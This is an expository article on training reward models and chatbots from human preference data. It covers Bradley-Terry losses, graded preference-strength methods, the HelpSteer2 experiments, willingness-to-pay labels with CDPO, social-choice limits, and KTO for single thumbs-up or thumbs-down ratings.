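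The loss uses only the direction of each choice, but the scores still reflect the strength of the preference. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions behind this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator misjudges that value by their own amount, and the difference between an annotator's errors on the two answers follows a logistic distribution. A strong preference therefore appears as a choice that nearly every annotator makes.

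In public arenas where users compare chatbots, developers can count users' choices. Sun and colleagues mention one with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. In a reward model's training data, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the model has to generalize from similar texts. Like thumbs ratings, these choices show how strong a preference is only when people disagree. If annotators choose the detailed answer over the brief one in 73% of comparisons, the model can learn to score detailed answers about 1 point higher. If they always chose the detailed answer, the loss would push the difference up without limit, whether their preference was slight or strong.

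### Four ways to add strength

Afsharrad and colleagues compare four ways of using the annotators' grades.

| Method | Penalty for a pair | What the grade sets |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(*d* − *m*) | The lead *m* that the chosen answer should have |
| Scaling | −*m* log σ(*d*) | The weight *m* of the pair |
| Soft labels | −*q* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *q*) log σ(−*d*) | The probability *q* that the chosen answer is better |
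| Ordinal regression | −log [F(*t*ᵤ − *d*) − F(*t*ₗ − *d*)] | The interval between two learned thresholds, *t*ₗ and *t*ᵤ |

Meta's Llama 2 team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four levels of preference. With a margin of 3, the chosen answer's score has to be 3 points further ahead to get the same penalty as it would without a margin. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced scaling in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which multiplies each pair's penalty by a weight based on the strength of the preference. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 have the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once.

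Neither method penalizes a lead for being too large, even if the annotator called the answer only slightly better, but soft labels do. Apple's developers, for example, used probabilities such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% as labels. With a label of 75%, the penalty is smallest when the chosen answer is 1.1 points ahead and grows if the lead is larger.

Someone has to choose the margins, weights or probabilities by hand. Ordinal regression instead learns its thresholds and the scores together from the data, using the general formula from the first section. With three strengths in each direction and a middle level for ties, there are seven levels and six thresholds. If "A is much better" should mean the same as "B is much worse", the thresholds are symmetric around zero and the model has to learn only three of them.

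If the model places every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and learned thresholds together always improves the fit, so training would keep increasing them. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds.

These methods can disagree about which answer is better. Suppose ten people compare answers A and B. Four say that A is much better, and six say that B is slightly better. If a model can set the difference for this pair freely, it learns the following values:

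| Loss | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|
| Direction only | −0.41 |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | −0.40 |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 0.69 |
| Soft labels of 95% and 75% | 0.12 |
| Ordinal regression, thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 0.72 |

Only the signs, not the sizes, are comparable across rows. Direction-only training ranks B first because most people prefer it. Three of the graded methods rank A first because its supporters feel more strongly. Leaving out preference strength therefore introduces bias only if the company wants the answer that people like most on average.

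When the order of the answers isn't in dispute, grades mainly reduce the number of comparisons needed. With the thresholds in the last row, a binary comparison keeps 78% of the Fisher information of a graded one if the two answers are equally good, 62% if they are 1 point apart, and 22% if they are 3 points apart. Grades should therefore add the most information where annotators agree on the winner, just as stars do when nearly all thumbs are up.

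### HelpSteer2 with and without strength

To compare ratings with comparisons on the same material, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate each of two answers to a prompt on a five-point scale. The annotators then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. This gave 6,766 pairs for training.

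They trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on these data and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. Each task has a better and a worse answer, and a reward model passes if it scores the better one higher, so guessing would score 50%. The rating-based model in the last row learned to predict the helpfulness rating of a single answer.

| Training signal | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
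|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Direction with margins | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Direction with scaling | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

Scaling reduced the error rate from 8.5% to 7.3%, eliminating about one error in seven. The gain is modest because a score near 92% on this many tasks has a standard error of about half a point, before counting variation between training runs. Training with margins used the same grades but didn't improve the overall score. Direction-only training did best on reasoning, where strength of preference may matter less because one answer to a mathematics or programming question is correct and the other isn't.

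The researchers' data cleaning probably made the direction-only model look worse. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar judgments were far apart, and then the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Those pairs contained much of the disagreement from which a direction-only model could have learned that some preferences are weak.

Ratings and comparisons agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings, but they also contained different information. When two answers had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Converting ratings into comparisons worked poorly in the researchers' early experiments, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that people compare two things more accurately when asked to do so directly than when the comparison is worked out from their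 separate estimates.

Training on both ratings and comparisons worked best. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0, and trained it further on comparisons. Its score rose to 93.7 with scaling, stayed at 93.0 with margins, and fell to 92.7 with direction only. After a further adjustment to its parameters, the scaled model scored 94.1 and led a public ranking of more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

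More detailed feedback didn't always help. The annotators had also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers trained models to write such an explanation before naming the better answer. These models scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for models of the same type that only had to name the better answer.

The grades made no clear difference to finished chatbots. Wang and colleagues trained three chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares chatbots' answers, the direction-only version scored 40.4, the margin version 41.1 and the scaled version 41.0, each with a standard error of about 1.7. On a harder test, Arena Hard, all three scored between 52.6 and 52.9, give or take nearly 3 points.

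### Labels that are right on average

Liu and colleagues give conditions under which finer grades are never worse in theory. They turn each judgment into a number *Z* between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "A is slightly better", and make one assumption, which they call marginal unbiasedness:

average of *Z* for a pair = share of the population that prefers A

Binary labels average to the share of people who prefer A if the annotators are a random sample of the population. Finer labels do too if they work like stochastic rounding. If 70% of people prefer A, a binary label has a variance of 0.21. With a middle level of 0.5, the label can be 0.5 in 60% of cases and 1 in the other 40%, which keeps the average at 0.7 but lowers the variance to 0.06. With levels at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the variance can be as low as 0.02.

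The soft-label penalty is linear in the label *Z*, so its expected value depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, binary and graded labels with the same average would therefore lead to the same reward model. With limited data, such binary labels add sampling error but no systematic bias.

For limited data, Liu and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a type of model can fit random noise. The lower it is, the more reliably good results on the training data carry over to new data of the same kind. They treat a coarse label as a fine one plus rounding noise that averages zero, and prove that removing this noise never raises the complexity. Exact shares are therefore at least as good as any graded labels, which are at least as good as binary ones. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is.

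The assumption is much more demanding for graded labels than it looks, because it requires a grade of how much better an answer is to match the share of people who prefer it. Suppose A and B are identical except that B has a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers A, so the share who prefer it is 100%, but everyone would say that A is only "slightly better", which gives an average of 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. That would fix the meaning of the label, but annotators would then have to guess other people's opinions.

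The researchers defend the assumption by citing a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But everyone in the contest was estimating the same quantity in pounds, while people who say "slightly better" have no common unit.

The experiments avoided this problem by using a reward model with 27 billion parameters, instead of people, to produce the labels. The model estimated the probability that each answer was better, and the researchers rounded these probabilities at random to two, three or five levels. They then trained two small models, Llama with 1 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, five times for each type of label. The table shows the percentage of pairs the small models ordered correctly, and RewardBench is the new kind of data.

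| Labels | Llama, similar data | Llama, new data | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On new data, five levels raised Llama's accuracy by 4.3 points, 3.5 of which came from adding the third level. For Gemma, nearly all of the gain came from the third level. Adding a middle level also helped most when estimating an average opinion.

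On data similar to the training data, however, the differences in accuracy were small and no larger than the usual variation between runs. This fits the theory poorly, because its guarantee covers similar data, not new kinds. The gains on new data may have come from the large model that supplied the labels. That model ranked first on RewardBench, and finer labels pass on more of what it has learned. Human annotators' grades might not help in the same way.

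In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 but replaced some of them with ties. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, accuracy on similar data rose by about one percentage point. Accuracy on new data showed no consistent trend. For Llama, it was 76.6% without ties, 75.5% when half the comparisons were ties, and 77.5% when three-quarters were. When all the comparisons were ties, the models learned nothing useful.

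Ties had a much larger effect on how far apart the models set their scores. Without them, Gemma ordered 93.6% of similar pairs correctly but made the differences between scores far too large. Its average penalty against the large model's probabilities was 6.48, while a model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have had a penalty of 0.69. With a quarter of ties, Gemma's penalty fell to 0.60.

### Fewer errors and smaller rewards

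Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and once with ordinal regression and symmetric thresholds. On RewardBench, the plain model scored the worse answer higher 433 times and the ordinal model 282 times, a reduction of 35%. In these errors, the plain model scored the worse answer 3.83 points higher on average, and the ordinal model 0.50 points higher. The researchers describe this 87% fall as a dramatic improvement in the severity of errors, but a change in the overall size of score differences may also explain part of it.

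Rewards have no natural unit, though. Dividing every score of the plain model by 7.6 would also reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing the order of any two answers. The two training methods are likely to produce different scales. The plain loss keeps falling as the scores of correctly ordered pairs move further apart, so repeated training can inflate the scores. Ordinal regression prevents this with a penalty on the thresholds. In the researchers' tests on another dataset, the scores grew without limit when they removed the penalty and settled within a few points of zero when they restored it.

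The largest errors were about 20 points for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, or 5.2 and 5.0 times each model's average error. Relative to average error, the plain model's worst mistakes look hardly worse than the ordinal model's. A fairer measure would divide each model's errors by the typical difference between its scores.

Uniformly rescaling a reward model's scores matters little in practice. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, which is enough for picking the best of several answers to the same prompt. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which cancels any uniform change of scale. Other training methods weigh the reward against a penalty for departing from the original model, and developers can adjust that penalty to match the new scale.

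The drop from 433 errors to 282 can't come from a change of scale, because the number of errors depends only on the order of the scores. It is better evidence for using preference strength, but it comes from one base model and one training run per method. The 282 errors are also hard to reconcile with the study's main results. They amount to 9.4% of the tasks, but in the main results the ordinal model had a higher error rate in three of the four categories, so the two analyses may have used different versions of the model.

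The main results compare only methods that use strength. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. They tested the results on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which has its own set of paired answers. Averaging the six scores for each method gives:

| Training loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
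| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaling | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal regression, free thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Penalty for every threshold on the wrong side | 75.3 | 60.7 |

Symmetric ordinal regression has the best averages, but it came first in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. The version with free thresholds scored more than 3 points lower on both benchmarks, although the two versions differ by only three numbers in a model with billions of parameters. This suggests that scores vary a lot between training runs, and the researchers used only one random seed.

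The results in the table also partly replicate Wang and colleagues' finding that scaling beats margins. Scaling did better in five of the six comparisons on RewardBench but in only two of the six on RM-Bench.

Another experiment suggests that the exact grades matter little for ranking answers. The researchers randomly moved every training label up or down one level, where the scale allowed it. A "slightly better" could become a "better" or a tie, but not a preference for the other answer. The model trained on these labels scored 84.6 on RewardBench, compared with 84.3 for the model trained on the original labels. When the researchers instead replaced half of the labels with random ones, which often reversed the preference, the score fell to 75.7.

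Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned thresholds absorb annotators' systematic habits, but no set of thresholds can undo random shifts up or down in the labels. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark mostly tests which of two responses is preferred, and the changed labels largely preserved that preference.

Strength labels are more clearly useful if developers want to predict how strong a preference is. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, ordinal regression predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the other losses, and the best of these predicted the exact level 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7% of the time.

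This comparison makes ordinal regression look better than it should, because the alternatives did worse than a trivial guess. In HelpSteer2 as a whole, about 22% of pairs have an average preference of zero and another 33% have a slight preference. If the test pairs have the same mix, always guessing "no preference" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. Ordinal regression also beats this guess, but by less than it beats the alternatives.

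### More levels can mean more training data

Finer ratings can also improve a model that isn't trained on how strong each preference is. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that chatbot answers to prompts about gender were toxic. The researchers then made two coarser versions of the 5,475 ratings, one with three levels and one with only "agree" and "disagree", which left out the neutral ratings.

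The researchers trained seven language models on each version, using DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 with five levels, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The reduction with five levels was 22% larger than with two, a statistically significant difference.

DPO used only the order of two ratings from these data. If a participant strongly disagreed that one answer was toxic and merely disagreed that another was, DPO treated the first answer as better but ignored the size of the difference. The extra rating levels could therefore only break ties, which produced more pairs to learn from.

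Reducing five-level ratings to two levels can greatly reduce the number of pairs available for training. If participants used all five levels equally often, the two ratings would differ in 80% of random pairs. Merging the levels on each side of neutral would reduce this to 64%. Dropping the neutral ratings as well would leave 32% of the original pairs with a usable order, so the two-level model would have less than half as many training pairs as the five-level model.

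Real ratings are less evenly spread, but the experiment still compares different amounts of data as well as different numbers of rating levels. Giving all three models the same number of pairs could separate the two effects. In practice, though, losing pairs is a real disadvantage of coarse ratings, since two answers that both get a thumbs up provide no comparison. Ali and colleagues also note that converting five-point ratings may not give the answers people would have chosen on a shorter scale.

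### When annotators disagree about strength

Grades add little if annotators can't agree on them. In Wang and colleagues' data, agreement between annotators had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Roughly speaking, half of the variation in a single graded judgment reflects something another annotator would also see. If the other half is independent between annotators, averaging three judgments raises the shared part to about 74%.

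Wang and colleagues report a much higher agreement of 0.878 for their final data, after keeping the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread or an average near zero. Removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so the figure does not measure how reliably people grade answers. A company that collected one graded judgment per pair would have much noisier grades than those in this experiment.

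Ali and colleagues found even more disagreement about toxicity and the other qualities they asked about. People gave different ratings to the same answer in 85% of cases. Agreement on toxicity, measured with a similar statistic, was between 0.33 and 0.44 even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning.

How the researchers handled this disagreement mattered more than the number of levels. All of these models used five-point ratings:

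| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rating per answer, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The gap between using every rating and using the majority rating is 0.084, nearly twice the gap between five levels and two. The amount of data also differs, because requiring full agreement excludes most answers. But the average and the majority rating both give one label per answer, and the average did much better. Part of the reason may be that the average can fall between the levels most people chose, so it retains some information about the minority.

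An average can still hide strong disagreement between annotators. The average preference between answers A and B is zero if two annotators find them about equally good, but also if one finds A much better and the other finds B much better. A reward model trained on averages would learn in both cases that the answers are interchangeable, although in the second case each user would be much happier with one of them. Developers need the individual grades to tell the two cases apart, because labels that record only which answer is better would be split evenly in both.

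## Asking people how much better an answer is

Fine-tuning a language model improves some of its answers and makes others worse, so developers have to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others. A binary comparison doesn't help with this because it shows only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, not how much better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model a developer would prefer, however many comparisons people make.

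They also observed the trade-offs in a real training run. They trained a model on binary comparisons with DPO and tracked its loss on 100 prompts outside the training data. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended up higher than before training.

### One serious error and two small improvements

Suppose a company is choosing between models A and B, whose answers differ on only three prompts. On a medical question, A gives correct advice and B makes a dangerous mistake. On the other two prompts, B's wording is slightly better. The table extends an example from Whitfill and Slocum to two companies, one with a general chatbot and one with a marketing tool that hardly anyone asks about medicine.

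| Prompt | Better answer | Value to the chatbot company | Value to the marketing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Email | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product description | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better model overall | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 0.1 |

Both companies record one win for A and two for B. A method that counts wins picks B, which is a terrible choice for the chatbot company, but a method that picked A from the same data would be wrong for the marketing company.

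The proof generalizes this example using two models, A and B, that differ on two prompts, with A better on one and B better on the other. Two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so one prefers A overall and the other prefers B. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both and is wrong for one of them. Further comparisons only repeat the same labels, so this error is a bias that more data can't remove.

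Whitfill and Slocum assume that the only preferences to satisfy are the developer's, and that every label correctly reports which answer the developer prefers. They also assume that the developer can rank all models consistently, that small changes in a model don't cause jumps in the ranking, and that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't reverse their order. Under these conditions, a model's value is a sum over prompts, with each possible answer weighted by how likely the model is to give it. To choose a model, the developer therefore has to measure improvements on different prompts in the same unit.

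Adding a few rating levels reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. If people call the medical correction "much better" and each of the two wording changes "slightly better", the right choice depends on whether one "much better" is worth more than two "slightly betters", which the labels alone don't show.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a method that works for every set of preferences, but it doesn't show how often counting wins picks the wrong model in practice.

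### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure in money how much better one answer is than another. Labelers ranked two answers and entered the most they would be happy to pay for the better one instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical. For some of the data, the researchers set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asked labelers to value other improvements relative to it.

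Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments. They reported that each judgment took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. One labeler valued a proper answer about data structures 6.34 higher than the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another pair, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the better one was valued only 0.13 higher.

To use an amount *w* in training, the researchers replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error:

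(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer − *w*)²

The DPO version is cardinal direct preference optimization, or CDPO. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was. The two models start out identical, so all scores start at zero and DPO at first pushes equally hard on every pair. CDPO pushes in proportion to *w*, so an improvement worth 100 gets 500 times the push of one worth 0.2.

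As training continues, DPO pushes harder on the pairs the model gets most wrong, even when one answer is barely better than the other. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs of solutions to an optimization problem. In the first pair, the better solution is worth 10 more, and the model gives it a 50% chance of winning. In the second, the better solution is worth only 0.01 more, and the model gives it an 8% chance. DPO therefore pushes nearly twice as hard on the second pair.

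Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximizing the total value always produces the preferred model if the amounts are accurate for every pair. The proof holds only if $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1.

### How much the amounts helped

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. With so few differences, DPO essentially counts how many answers are better, while CDPO adds up how much better they are. In 90.3% of 401 trials, labelers considered the model that CDPO favoured at least as good as the other, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

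The methods disagreed in only 48 trials. CDPO's choice was acceptable in 44 of them and DPO's in 16, which implies that labelers had no preference in 12. Counting wins therefore usually gave the right answer, but the amounts were a much better guide when the methods disagreed. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

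In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the labelers. CDPO was given the exact difference between the model's scores for two answers, while DPO was given only which answer scored higher. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. These conditions suited CDPO unusually well because the score differences contained no errors, and DPO's labels contained no random disagreement, which could have indicated how strongly one answer was preferred.

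The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the labelers' real judgments. The first five rows show how often the trained model gave the higher score to the answer the labeler preferred.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
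| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO did better on important pairs and worse on matters of style. But neither method did much better than guessing on all pairs, and the results depended heavily on β, a setting that controls how far the model may depart from the original. CDPO scored 65% on all pairs and DPO 50% with a lower β, but both scored 34%, well below guessing, with a higher one. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more often, but that is only about ten more wins on 500 questions. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

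### What noisy choices reveal

The Bradley-Terry model lets developers infer how much better an answer is from the share of people who choose it. Suppose the medical correction is worth 3 to one company and 0.3 to another. The first company's labelers would choose it 95% of the time and the second's 57%, so the two companies' data would differ and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore depends on the labels having no noise.

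Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, had already proved that unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise reveal the size of differences in value, while comparisons without noise reveal only the order. They stress that the first result depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times.

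Even if the form is right, large differences are very hard to measure this way. At a difference of 10, people would choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. At 100, they would never do so in practice, so no realistic amount of data could tell the two apart.

Whitfill and Slocum also reject the Bradley-Terry model itself, and their objection is strong. They argue that a dangerous medical error would make nearly everyone choose the other answer, but so would an obvious spelling mistake, like the one in the previous section. The share of people who prefer an answer can therefore reflect how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters.

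Their statistical evidence is weaker. They argue that the model implies a logistic distribution of amounts, whereas the labelers' amounts were more tightly bunched. But the model assumes logistic errors in judging each pair and makes no assumption about how the true differences vary between pairs. They also found that CDPO predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO. That shows the amounts weren't just noise, but only CDPO had trained on amounts.

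*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement between people can be a better guide to the strength of a preference than people's own reports. It used a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers and said whether their preference was slight or clear. Its method ranks the comparisons by strength and trains a reward model to give stronger preferences larger score differences. Measuring strength by agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark in the previous section, by 3.0 points over ordinary training, while using the stated strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison gives agreement an advantage, because agreement pools four people's judgments, while each stated strength comes from one person and has only two levels. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model ranks answers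 correctly, so the result doesn't show that agreement measures importance.

### When people value the same answer differently

Disagreement can also come from lasting differences between people. If everyone values answer A 0.4 more than answer B, A wins 60% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. A also wins 60% if 82% of people value it 1 more than B and the other 18% value B 6 more than A, but then B has the higher average value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ambiguity is unavoidable unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage.

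Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value this can cost. They let each person's values run from 0 to 1 and used a parameter β, here a measure of how consistently people choose the better answer. If each person makes one comparison, then for any training method there is a population in which the best possible average value is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

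times what the method achieves. With β = 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5. This is again a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a different loss function that recovers the correct order of average values from binary comparisons under what they call mild assumptions. Those assumptions have to exclude one of the two populations above, because both populations produce identical comparisons of A and B. Another solution is to collect more comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, given some conditions on its structure.

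### Binary questions that measure strength

The impossibility result applies specifically to the question "Which of these two answers to this prompt is better?" Other questions with two possible replies can reveal how strong a preference is even without noise, as Skalse and colleagues show for choices between lotteries. The chatbot company could ask someone to choose between a certain improvement to the email and a small chance of correcting the medical answer. If the person is indifferent when the chance is 1 in 500, they value the correction 500 times as much as the improvement.

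A company could also ask "Would you pay $5 for this improvement?" and raise or lower the price after each reply, like the movable thresholds in the section on averages. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* mentions lottery choices as future work. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), researchers infer willingness to pay from choices between travel options, although language models make the choices.

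People can also compare whole systems. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes people choosing between policies for allocating donor hearts. Six measures summarize each policy, including years of life gained and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients, and the choices show how people trade one measure against another. Chatbots are harder to compare this way because they differ on too many prompts to summarize in six numbers. Whitfill and Slocum suggest a labeler might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

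Sun and colleagues recommend training reward models on comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that this makes sense only if a single scale of value covers all prompts. Noise-free comparisons would also only rank the answers, without showing how large the improvements are. Asking people which of two improvements matters more is closer to what the developer needs.

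Scores comparable across prompts are also useful for selecting training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to pick the best answers from a pool covering many prompts. The model that most accurately ranked answers to the same prompt picked a worse set than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating.

### Whether money is a fair scale

Money gives all prompts a common unit, but a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeler's amounts. This works if all labelers see a similar mix of prompts. If one labeler rated mostly medical answers and another mostly poems, the division would make a typical medical correction count as much as a typical improvement to a poem. Only one labeler priced each pair in the training data, so no one could detect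 this distortion by comparing different labelers' amounts for the same pair.

The labelers earned about $15 an hour, which limits how much they would pay to avoid even a fatal mistake. They also wouldn't suffer the consequences of bad advice to someone else, so their willingness to pay may understate how much avoiding that advice matters to the user or the company.

The labelers never paid, so they could name any amount. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis as evidence that what people say they would pay isn't very different from what they do pay. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor wouldn't change which model is chosen, but exaggerating more for some kinds of prompts, such as those that sound alarming, would bias the choice.

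It is also unclear how reliable the amounts are. Labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples, but this seems to refer to which answer they preferred, not how close their amounts were. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often form preferences on the spot when asked, especially about values. That would affect binary choices too, but an invented amount can do more damage because CDPO gives large amounts more influence. To check for this, researchers could ask the same people to price the same improvements again some weeks later. They could also use three answers to one prompt and test whether the amounts for going from worst to middle and from middle to best add up to the amount for going straight from worst to best.

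## Chatbots trained on users' thumbs

Comparisons, grades and prices all require someone to look at two answers to the same prompt. Chatbot users normally see one answer, and the few who rate it usually give only a thumbs up or thumbs down. DPO trains a model to favor one answer over another to the same prompt, so it can't learn from a thumbs up on a poem and a thumbs down on tax advice. To train on unpaired ratings like these, developers need a method that learns from each answer separately.

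### How KTO learns from single answers

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO scores each answer with an implicit reward much like DPO's:

*r* = log (probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

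If the reward reaches 10, the model has become about 22,000 times as likely to give that exact answer. For an answer of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), each token's probability only has to rise by about 5% to produce this change.

KTO then compares *r* with a reference point, *z*₀, which stands for the average reward of the answers the model would now give. Generating new answers to measure this would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the training examples. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses 0. The value of an answer is then

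thumbs up: *w*₊ σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))

thumbs down: *w*₋ σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))

where σ is the logistic function, *w*₊ and *w*₋ are weights, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Training raises the total value, so it moves liked answers above the reference point and disliked answers below it. With a β of 0.1, a weight of 1 and a reference point of 0, a liked answer whose reward rises from 0 to 10 gains value, from 0.50 to 0.73.

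The reference point discourages the model from making a liked answer more likely by using the same cheerful phrases after every prompt. That would make the mismatched answers more likely too, and if the reference point also rose to 10, the liked answer's value would stay at 0.50. To raise that value, the model has to learn what makes the answer suit its prompt.

The two weights deal with lopsided ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that all the thumbs up together should count 1 to 1.5 times as much as all the thumbs down. If 90% of thumbs are up, each thumbs down should therefore count six to nine times as much as a thumbs up. They suggest giving thumbs down even more weight when the main aim is to avoid bad answers, such as toxic ones.

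### Single answers against pairs

To compare KTO with DPO, the researchers took existing comparisons and split each into a thumbs up for the preferred answer and a thumbs down for the other. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to judge the results. KTO did about as well as DPO when both started from a model that had already been trained to imitate good answers. Without that stage, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly on two, and the methods did not differ significantly on the four smaller Pythia models.

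In another test, they also tried keeping only one of the two answers to each prompt, which removes the pairs and halves the data:

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Varied reasoning (BBH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on feedback | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO, both answers | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

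On a different dataset, keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data. The KTO model still won 63.1% of its comparisons with reference answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the difference could be chance, but KTO lost little from the smaller dataset. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers deleted 90% of the thumbs up and raised the weight of the rest to about 13.

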